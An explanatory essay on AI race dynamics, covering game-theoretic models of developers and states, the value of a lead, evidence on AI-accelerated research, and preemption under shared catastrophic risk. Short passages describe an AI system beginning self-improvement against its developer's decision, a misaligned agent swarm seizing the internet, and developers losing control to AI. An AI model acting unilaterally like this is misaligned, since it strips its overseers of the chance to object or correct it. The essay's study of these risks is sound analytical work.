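# AI race dynamics and irreversible action before others can object

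## What it means to act first, alone and irreversibly

In artificial intelligence (AI), race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster, or with less care, because others might reach the same goal first. This pressure matters most when a competitor can act alone and irreversibly, since the people affected may learn of the action only afterwards. Companies and governments can be in that position, and so, in principle, can AI systems acting on their own. Much of the reasoning about such situations comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

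Suppose two frontier developers, A and B (companies that build the most capable AI models), each have a system that could start building its own successor tonight. The successor would be better and could then build a better one still. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, or "full" recursive self-improvement if no human takes part. Each company must decide before morning whether to begin, without knowing what the other will do.

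Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models this choice as a button that each of two players can press or leave alone. He admits that the button is a simplification. Some processes called self-improvement will fizzle out, and developers already give AI part of the work of building the next model. A company could pass the critical point without ever deciding to, unless someone had first defined a clear threshold and treated crossing it as a decision.

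If the process takes off, it might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The main technical worry is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Conitzer doubts that people could keep correcting such a system during a real take-off, because the process might move too fast and the judgments might be too hard for them.

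### Four conditions, together and apart

A acts under race dynamics if it presses the button partly because B might. Its press is also a unilateral action, a step that one actor can take without the consent of others whom it affects. B has no veto, and neither does anybody else. (Where several well-meaning actors each have that power, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for all, a problem that goes by the name of the unilateralist's curse.)

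An irreversible step is an action that nobody can undo, or that people can undo only with so much difficulty or delay that undoing it is useless. The press may be reversible for some hours. While the successor exists only on A's servers, A can switch them off and lose only the electricity used that night. Once copies have spread elsewhere, switching off the servers achieves little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that irreversibility deserves its own category because people ordinarily make a technology safer by learning from its failures, and an unrecoverable catastrophe leaves nobody in a position to learn.

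The time to object is the time others have to notice a step, decide they oppose it and stop it before it becomes irreversible. If A starts a process at midnight, no one can stop it after four in the morning, and B finds out at breakfast, then B had no time to object.

Tonight's case combines a race, a unilateral action, an irreversible step and no time to object, but these can occur separately. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with reversible moves. Two companies each choose a speed of development, from zero to full, and can slow down, pause or resume at any moment. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so each is always under pressure to keep up. The only irreversible event in the model is a disaster, which becomes possible once the leading company's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold, and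 which permanently ends both companies' profits.

A developer with no rivals could still act without asking anyone, which would be unilateral and perhaps irreversible but not part of a race. Every government might instead agree to take the same step together after ten years of public hearings. The step could be just as permanent, but there would be no race and people would have ample time to object. A company that changes its chatbot overnight gives its customers no time to object, but it can reverse the change within the week.

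The conditions do reinforce one another, though. In a variant of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's internal progress stays hidden until release. The longer it stays hidden, the larger the lead the company can build before its rival can respond, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a safe pace. By leaving less time to object, this secrecy strengthens the race.

### Two games that look alike

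An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate it with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Both going to the same shop is an equilibrium, whichever shop it is. An equilibrium is stable, but it may still be bad for every player.

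Conitzer gives the two developers simple payoffs. A developer that starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other gains nothing from it. Each start also causes an expected damage of *r*, which falls on both developers equally whoever caused it. Suppose that the damages add up, so that two starts do twice the harm of one, and set *r* at 3/4. The result is a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

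| | B waits | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −3/4, 1/4 |
| **A starts** | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 |

If B waits, A gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by waiting. If B starts, A loses 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by waiting. Starting is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both start and both lose 1/2. Both would have preferred the top left cell, where they both wait and get 0.

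Even if B has promised to wait and A believes the promise completely, A still does better by starting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument depends only on each player knowing its own payoffs, not on what it believes about the other. Players in this game will hold back only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for starting.

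Now suppose that the damages do not add up at all. Either the process ends in ruin no matter who starts it, or it is safe no matter who starts it, and a second start adds no further danger. Set *r* higher, at 3/2. This gives a coordination game, of the kind that game theorists call a stag hunt:

| | B waits | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| **A starts** | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |

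If B starts, A should start too, because the danger exists either way and starting at least gives A the benefit. But if B waits, A loses 1/2 by starting and nothing by waiting. There are two equilibria, one in which both developers wait and one in which both start, and both developers prefer the first.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may contain extremely flammable materials. If the materials are there, one candle burns down the whole house, and a second makes the loss no worse. Either tenant, living alone, would not light one, but a tenant who is sure that the neighbour will has no reason to abstain. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles, since doing nothing is the obvious default. His best explanation is habit: the tenants used to light tiny candles, and although the shop now sells only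 huge ones, each still expects the other to carry on.

In this game, A loses 1/2 by starting, whatever B does. By waiting, A loses nothing if B also waits and 3/2 if B starts. Waiting is therefore better for A only if A puts the chance that B will wait above two-thirds. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, has a version with hunters, in which a hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, a share of a stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields 0. Hunting stag is better for a hunter there only if they are more than 75 percent confident that the other will too. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either will hunt hare, even though both would be better off hunting stag together.

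In Conitzer's coordination game, a self-interested developer has reason to wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is at least 1/*r*, where *r* rises with the harm they would share. That threshold is one in three when *r* is 3 and one in ten when *r* is 10. The worse the shared harm, the less the two developers need to trust each other, provided that each believes the harm is that bad.

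Two things separate the tables: the size of the risk and whether a second start adds to it. Conitzer thinks the truth about the latter probably lies somewhere between his extremes. Take the halfway case, in which a second start adds half as much damage as the first. The same arithmetic then gives four ranges:

- With *r* below 2/3, both developers start and both come out ahead.
- Between 2/3 and 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma.
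- Between 1 and 2, they face a coordination game.
- Above 2, starting hurts the developer that does it whatever the other does, and self-interest alone keeps both hands off the button.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different race game. When players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the equilibrium depends on the probability that an unsafe player loses everything. Below about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Between about 0.515 and about 0.921, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above that range it is the only one. So people who dispute whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma may agree about the logic but disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

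A well-known way out of the prisoner's dilemma is to play it repeatedly. Skyrms gives an example in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose there is always a 60 percent chance of another round. A player whose partner will never cooperate again after a defection can expect a total of 5 by cooperating throughout and 4.5 by defecting. Repetition turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which trust can help sustain cooperation. But this depends on the prospect of another round. If a developer takes an irreversible step, its rival may have no way to punish it by withholding cooperation later, which would return them to the one-shot game.

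Neither table shows payoffs for anyone besides the two developers. In the game where damages add up, if *r* is 1/4, both developers gain 1/2 when both start, but a bystander who bears the same damage and shares none of the benefit loses 1/2. An outcome that suits every competitor can therefore be one that others would have stopped if they had had time. (Conitzer sets the benefit to others at zero for simplicity and allows that it could be positive or negative.) The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise count only their own lost profits in a disaster, and the two economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also weighed the losses to society.

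### Developers, states and AI systems

Players A and B could be companies or countries, and writers on the subject often move between the two. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines "competitive dynamics" for its expert panel as including competition "by AI developers or state-like actors". But claims about companies rest on different grounds from claims about countries.

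Claims about developers mostly concern profit, market position and what rivals can see of each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh's results are about developers, though they think the results might extend to competition between the United States and China. Developers are also subject to governments. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that a national government could therefore end a race between companies peacefully, whereas ending a race between countries would take unprecedented international coordination. Races between state-backed companies fall in between, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes them from races strictly between companies and races directly between states.

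Claims about states focus on security and survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, though only the order of the numbers matters. The 0 reflects the fear that AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue instead that states face a coordination game, because a race would bring such a risk of war, loss of control and domestic upheaval that each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would.

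A state could persuade itself to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by treating a rival's behaviour as fixed. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, building looks like the smaller risk. But if American restraint reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent, the same reasoning would favour waiting.

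According to Roussel and colleagues, whether states race depends on how governments weigh the danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence against the prize of winning. If they fear a rival's victory more than the catastrophe, a race is the only stable outcome. This is most likely when the two states are nearly level. If they fear the catastrophe more, the outcome can depend on whether they trust each other. In a third case, which neither table shows, it is rational for the leader to pause, but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

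AI systems acting on their own need separate treatment, because the payoffs in the tables belong to people and institutions. A misaligned system may not share its developer's reasons for waiting. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish autonomous misalignment, competitive deployment, human misuse and organisational failure, because these may differ in their causes and in the safeguards they call for. An argument that companies will race is not evidence that their systems will act without permission, though a hurried company may well be worse at noticing if they do. *Keep the Future Human* describes one possible end to a race in which the developers on both sides lose control and the AI itself wins.

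In the two-company example, A might decide to wait, but its system might begin anyway. The system would then be acting unilaterally, and A would be among those who needed time to object.

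## What coming first in AI is worth

In Conitzer's tables, a developer gains the same benefit from starting whether or not its rival starts too, so nobody gains anything by being first. The case for a race between states assumes instead that the winner ends up far better off than the loser. The size of that difference depends on facts about AI. A developer that comes first might gain a few good months of sales or control over everything that happens afterwards.

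An ordinary first-mover advantage is whatever an actor gains by acting before its rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a far larger prize, a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages great enough for their holder to achieve complete domination of the world.

The argument that the winner of an AI race would hold a decisive advantage needs three premises:

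- A lead in AI compounds, because better AI helps its owner to build better AI still.
- A lead converts into military or economic power.
- Rivals cannot respond in time.

The argument fails if any of its three premises is false. If each premise is 70 percent likely to be true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34 percent.

### Whether a lead compounds

Most of the public evidence on compounding concerns one company, Anthropic. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in a confidential version, where its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above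 two. In September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card (the safety document released with a model) for its new model Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that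 faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and it very tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, slightly less than the doubling that Anthropic had said it had not reached.

The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders also can't verify much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

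Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made the stronger claim, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, likewise reports strong progress towards its goal of having an AI researcher by March 2028. But faster progress might still depend on a growing supply of researchers and chips, in which case it would slow down again once that supply stopped growing.

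Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating without that growing supply. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

1. **How much algorithms improve when research effort grows.** They put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. **How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.** This is the hardest of the three to measure.
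3. **How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.** They put this at about 6.5, with capability measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Cunningham and his co-authors' rough estimate, which relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is about 9 percent. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.09 gives about 0.6. On these numbers, an improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement about 60 percent as large, then one 36 percent as large, and the effect dies away. Cunningham and his co-authors stress how uncertain all this is. They also think the 9 percent has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

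So a doubled pace at Anthropic is compatible with a feedback loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. A doubled pace could also widen a leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and progress along it becomes twice as fast. The follower still reaches every point six months after the leader, but the leader now covers in those six months what used to take a year. Its lead in capability therefore doubles, which would matter a great deal if the two ever used their systems against each other.

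For a lead to grow in months as well, the leader must speed up more than its rivals. METR studied only one company, and Amodei thinks the same thing is starting to happen across the industry.

### How long leads last

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He had a reason to describe the gaps as small, because he was arguing that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice. But other estimates of the gap with China are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, and David Sacks, formerly President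 Trump's adviser on AI, has said six to nine months.

The gap is this small even though the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI. This is partly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Cunningham and his co-authors use the figure of 6.5, which means that doubling a developer's training compute raises its model's score by about 4.5 points, and halving it lowers the score by the same amount, however much compute the developer starts with.

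Followers also learn from leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt proven efficiency gains, read published research, and get the rest through espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. If that is right, following closely removes about half of the lead the United States would otherwise have.

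The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

A developer can also lose its lead by holding back a model. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as later writing that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own account of what it gave up, but if it is roughly accurate, four months were enough to lose much of a lead.

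All of these estimates are limited because outsiders can mostly compare only the models that developers release. METR found several unreleased models inside Anthropic, and they accounted for much of the recent acceleration. A developer that keeps its best system private may be further ahead than outsiders know, and its rivals can't learn from that system.

Bostrom's argument makes it possible to say how short a lead would be too short. If a take-off to superintelligence lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one begins, and even a lead of a few months is decisive. If it lasts several years, a lead of a few months leaves the rivals going through it nearly side by side. With the gaps that Amodei describes, an American company would need a take-off of a few months at most to get clear of its American rivals. It would have perhaps a year to get clear of the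 Chinese ones. Nobody has shown that a take-off would be that fast, but METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months. (METR added that it was not confident of this.)

### From a better model to power

A lead gives power only if its owner can do something important with it before others have an equally good system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes analysts' worries that a superintelligent system might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave a nuclear power without its deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that such plans would work, because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any advantage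 short-lived.

The economic case for coming first begins with the possibility that AI will speed up technological progress in general. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 50% chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. A country with a six-month lead in such a period would be ahead by what used to be several years of progress.

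The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on their newsletter AI Snake Oil that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They argue that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it used a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as a sign of the disease. They also point out that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

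If they are right, inventing a method first is worth fairly little. The inventing country's hospitals, factories and armed forces still have to learn to use it, and rivals can copy it in the meantime.

The figures on working hours are two years old, and the AI agents of 2026 can do much more. A bigger problem for the argument is that some uses of AI need hardly any adoption. A developer can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for anyone else, and that is where METR found the acceleration. A cyberattack doesn't need its victims' cooperation either. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet by infecting computers on a huge scale. If so, a state that controlled such a swarm could presumably do the same deliberately.

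Both sides could also be partly right. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI software, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A company could get far ahead in the narrow kind while hospitals and factories changed slowly. Whether this gave it a decisive advantage would depend on whether any of those narrow capabilities could serve as effective weapons.

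Business research offers some evidence on what coming first is worth in ordinary markets. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified three sources of advantage: a lead in technology, early control of scarce resources, and customers who find it hard to switch. They also described the benefits of following, since a latecomer can copy the pioneer and wait to see what works. They cite a finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of what the innovator had spent.

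Earlier studies had found that pioneers kept large market shares, but they tended to leave out pioneers that had failed. To avoid this problem, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). They found that 47 percent of pioneers failed and that the average pioneer's market share was 10 percent. Early market leaders did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

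AI developers are about as easy to copy as these pioneers were, but they sell a product that could help design its own successor, which none of the pioneers did. The shorter history of AI companies gives mixed evidence so far on what a lead is worth. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, although their best models are only about half a year behind. That could mean a small lead is worth a lot of money, but it could also reflect that most of the Chinese companies give their best models away, which makes it hard to earn much from them.

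### A prize that people believe in

A government decides whether to race based on what it thinks winning is worth, and the actual value affects only what happens later. For the view of American officials, Rendall and his co-authors quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They see no sign so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. The United States may therefore be racing mainly because of its own fears, as it did for a time with the atomic bomb.

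The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use show how much depends on the belief that the prize is decisive. The left column below gives their numbers, which assume that it is. The right column gives illustrative numbers for an ordinary prize, where a state that falls behind loses little and a state that races alone loses more than it gains.

| What happens | Payoff if the prize is decisive | Payoff if the prize is ordinary |
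|---|---|---|
| The state races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 2.5 |

Whatever its rival does, a state does better by racing if the prize is decisive and by holding back if the prize is ordinary. If both states wrongly believe that the prize is decisive, they race and get 2 each, when they could have held back and got 3 each.

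Now suppose a state is unsure whether there is a decisive prize and puts the chance at *p*. If the rival races, racing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 2.5 × (1 − *p*) on average, so racing is better when *p* is above one-fifth. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 2.5 + 1.5*p* on average and holding back is worth 3, so racing is better when *p* is above one-third. A state can therefore think a decisive prize probably doesn't exist and still have reason to race. The person who gave each of the three premises a 70 percent chance would put *p* just above one-third. If both states put *p* between one-fifth and one-third, they are in a coordination game, and each should do what it expects the other to do.

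The exact thresholds depend on the numbers in the table. They would be higher if racing also brought a serious risk of losing control of AI, because that would make racing worse in both columns. But they are so low for a realistic reason. Holding back when the prize is decisive leaves a state with 0, which is a much worse mistake than racing for nothing. Amodei reasons similarly when he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Models in which rivals preempt each other generally assume a decisive prize too.

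Better measurements might not change such a belief. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead is always better, and a government that thinks this way will never find its lead big enough to stop.

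Investors can also make a mistaken belief partly true by acting on it. AI developers buy much of their computing power with investors' money, so a developer that investors expect to win can buy more chips, which improve its chances. Investors' expectations can change quickly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that seemed to match the best American ones, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

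If the prize for coming first is ordinary, evidence of that could do more to slow the race than an appeal for restraint. AI companies hold some of the best evidence, and they have reasons not to share it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may well be right, but a rival government that reads the redacted report learns that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace and has to guess whether the doubling will continue.

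## Why rivals act sooner than either of them wants

Suppose a developer has built a powerful AI system that has a 60 percent chance of being safe. If the developer releases it today, the developer will gain 100 if the system is safe and lose 100 if it is not, for an average gain of 60 − 40 = 20. The developer could instead test the system for a year and release it only if it turns out to be safe. After the delay, a safe release would bring in about 83, and a 60 percent chance of 83 is worth about 50. The developer gains about 30 by waiting until it knows more. Economists call this gain the value of waiting.

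Now add a rival that may release a similar system during the year, with probability *q*. The developer would shut the rival out by releasing today. Suppose first that the developer would get nothing if the rival succeeded and would not be harmed if the rival failed. Waiting is then worth 50 if the rival stays out and 0 if it releases, which averages 50 × (1 − *q*). This drops below 20 once *q* exceeds 0.6.

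Suppose next that the rival's failure would also cost the developer 100. The rival's system has the same 40 percent chance of being unsafe, so a release by the rival costs the developer 40 on average. Waiting is now worth 50 × (1 − *q*) − 40 × *q*, or 50 − 90*q*, which drops below 20 once *q* exceeds one-third. A developer who thinks the rival will probably hold off all year may therefore still do better by releasing an untested system.

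Preemption means acting earlier than one would otherwise choose because a rival may act soon. An AI developer's rival can reason the same way, and if it sees the developer hurrying, it will think the developer more likely to act soon. One of them may then release an untested system, although both would have preferred to spend a year testing.

### Entering early to avoid coming second

Economists studied preemption long before anyone applied it to AI. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses firms that must each decide when to adopt a new technology. Each firm has a reason to wait because the technology gets cheaper over time, but the first to adopt it has the market to itself for a while.

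*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) plots this model for two firms with specific numbers. If we multiply the money amounts by 100 and measure time in years, the technology costs 100 at the start and gets about 8 percent cheaper each year. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 3 a year while it is the only adopter, and 1.2 a year once both have adopted. Both firms discount future money at 2 percent a year.

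With these numbers, a firm whose rival has already adopted does best to wait until about year 26, when the price has fallen to 12. Following is then worth about 28 in today's money. A firm that was sure of going first would adopt in year 15, at a price of 30, which would be worth about 36. Since 36 is more than 28, the other firm would rather adopt just before year 15 than follow. The first firm would then rather adopt just before that, and so on, until the date falls to a little after year 7, when the technology still costs 56. Any earlier, adoption would be so expensive that leading would be worth less than following.

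So one firm adopts about eight years before it would have chosen to, pays nearly twice as much, and ends up no better off than the firm that follows, because competing to be first has used up the whole benefit of being first. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that leading and following are always equally valuable when two firms compete this way, but not necessarily when more do. The result also depends on the firms being unable to commit to adoption dates in advance. Steg notes that costly preemption does not appear in an earlier model where they do commit.

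Fudenberg and Tirole also found that two rivals can both wait if they gain little enough from preempting each other. Steg's second set of numbers is an example. Each firm now has an existing business that earns 0.6 a year until the other firm adopts, and a sole adopter earns only 2.2 a year. If both firms wait and adopt together in about year 35, each gets about 42. A firm that adopted earlier, at the best possible time, would get about 41, so neither has a reason to do so. But if each expects the other to adopt earlier, they race, the first adoption comes in about year 13, and each gets about 35.

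Uncertainty can also make rivals wait. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms that can each pay to start research on the same invention. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably, and neither firm knows how long the discovery will take once it starts. In some cases, one firm rushes in early. In others, both wait longer than a firm with no rival would, because each fears starting a patent race. Once one firm starts, the other has less to gain from waiting and responds sooner, so the first firm's advantage doesn't last long.

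In a working-paper version from 2000, Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end. She calculates that this joint delay is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile and when discoveries take longer. If a discovery comes almost immediately after investment, the incentive to delay disappears, and the leader invests as soon as it expects to break even. Even when both firms could safely wait, a firm that fears its rival is about to start may start first. Weeds calls this somewhat irrational, since both would do better by waiting.

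AI developers may resemble the runners when they decide whether to begin an expensive and uncertain project. Their leads are short, so a company that starts early can expect its rivals to respond while they still have a good chance of overtaking it. If the next success might be decisive, developers would be more like the firms that rush in, because a decisive success would leave the follower no chance to respond.

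### How the size of a catastrophe can drop out

In these economic models, a firm that invests badly loses only its own money. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a shared catastrophe, which harms every competitor no matter who caused it. Tan argues that the size of the possible catastrophe makes no difference to when competitors act, even though a worse one might be expected to slow them down.

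Two players are each able to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of the AGI if it is safe.
- *I* is what the leader pays to deploy it.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the follower.
- *p* is the chance that the AGI is safe (the paper writes this as π).
- *D* is what each player loses if it is not safe.

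Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The follower suffers the full catastrophe even though it has deployed nothing. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is (1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*, because the term (1 − *p*)*D* appears in both and cancels. This difference is positive when *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. Above it, each player would rather lead than follow, however large *D* is.

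*D* does affect whether deploying is worthwhile. The leader's payoff is positive only when *V* is above the break-even threshold, (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*). A planner who cared about both players would wait even longer, because they would count *D* twice.

Set *I* at 1, *S* at 0 (so the winner takes everything) and *p* at 0.5. The thresholds are then:

| Lowest value of *V* at which ... | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
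|---|---|---|
| leading beats following | 2 | 2 |
| the leader breaks even | 12 | 102 |
| the two players together break even | 22 | 202 |

If an AGI is worth 10 and *D* is 100, the leader expects 5 − 50 − 1 = −46 and the follower expects −50. Each player would therefore rather lead than follow, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between the preemption threshold and the break-even threshold the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 2 to 12 when *D* is 10 and from 2 to 102 when *D* is 100, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of AGI values at which a player deploys at an expected loss.

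The paper's Proposition 3, which covers this widening, contains a sign error. It defines the width as the preemption threshold minus the break-even threshold and states that this increases with *D*, but the difference is negative and falls as *D* rises. Subtracting the preemption threshold from the break-even threshold gives a width that grows with *D*, so the conclusion stands.

When the winner takes everything, the cost *I* is the only term in the formula that holds a player back. Tan assumes the leader pays it when deploying, but an AI developer has already spent most of the money by then, because training comes before deployment. If little remains to be paid, the preemption threshold is close to zero, and a player that expects to be beaten would deploy an AGI of almost any value.

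Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows what AI could do, would not slow the race by itself. The players might decide that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* has cancelled out of the preemption threshold. They could also decide that catastrophe is more likely, which would lower *p* and raise the threshold. Lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.25 would double the preemption threshold from 2 to 4, making the players somewhat more careful, but the break-even threshold for *D* = 10 would rise much further, from 12 to 34.

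### The pull on an actor who thinks itself safer

So far both players have been equally likely to deploy a safe system. Suppose instead that one of them thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability *p*(self) and its rival's with a lower probability, *p*(rival). With *S* at 0, its payoffs are:

If it leads: *p*(self) × *V* − (1 − *p*(self)) × *D* − *I*

If it follows: −(1 − *p*(rival)) × *D*

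The two catastrophe terms no longer cancel. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives:

*p*(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*p*(self) − *p*(rival))

The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is an extra reason to go first. It equals the size of the catastrophe times the difference in safety.

Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. With *D* at 10, the extra pull is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the cost of deploying, so the preemption threshold falls from 2 to 0. If the AGI has no economic value, the developer expects −6 whether it or its rival deploys. With *D* at 100, it would strictly prefer to deploy the worthless system, because it expects −51 if it deploys and −60 if its rival does.

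When developers fear that a rival will deploy a dangerous system first, the prospect of a worse catastrophe leads them to deploy sooner. The developer that worries most about catastrophe and is most suspicious of its rivals has the strongest reason to hurry. It may sincerely believe this is the responsible choice, and it could be right if a rival really is about to deploy a more dangerous system.

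Two rival developers can each believe that their own system is more likely to be safe than the other's, but at most one of them can be right. If each system in fact has a 0.4 chance of being safe, both developers rush to protect the world from the other's system, and the world is no safer whichever wins. It may be less safe, because both would have cut short research that could have raised that chance.

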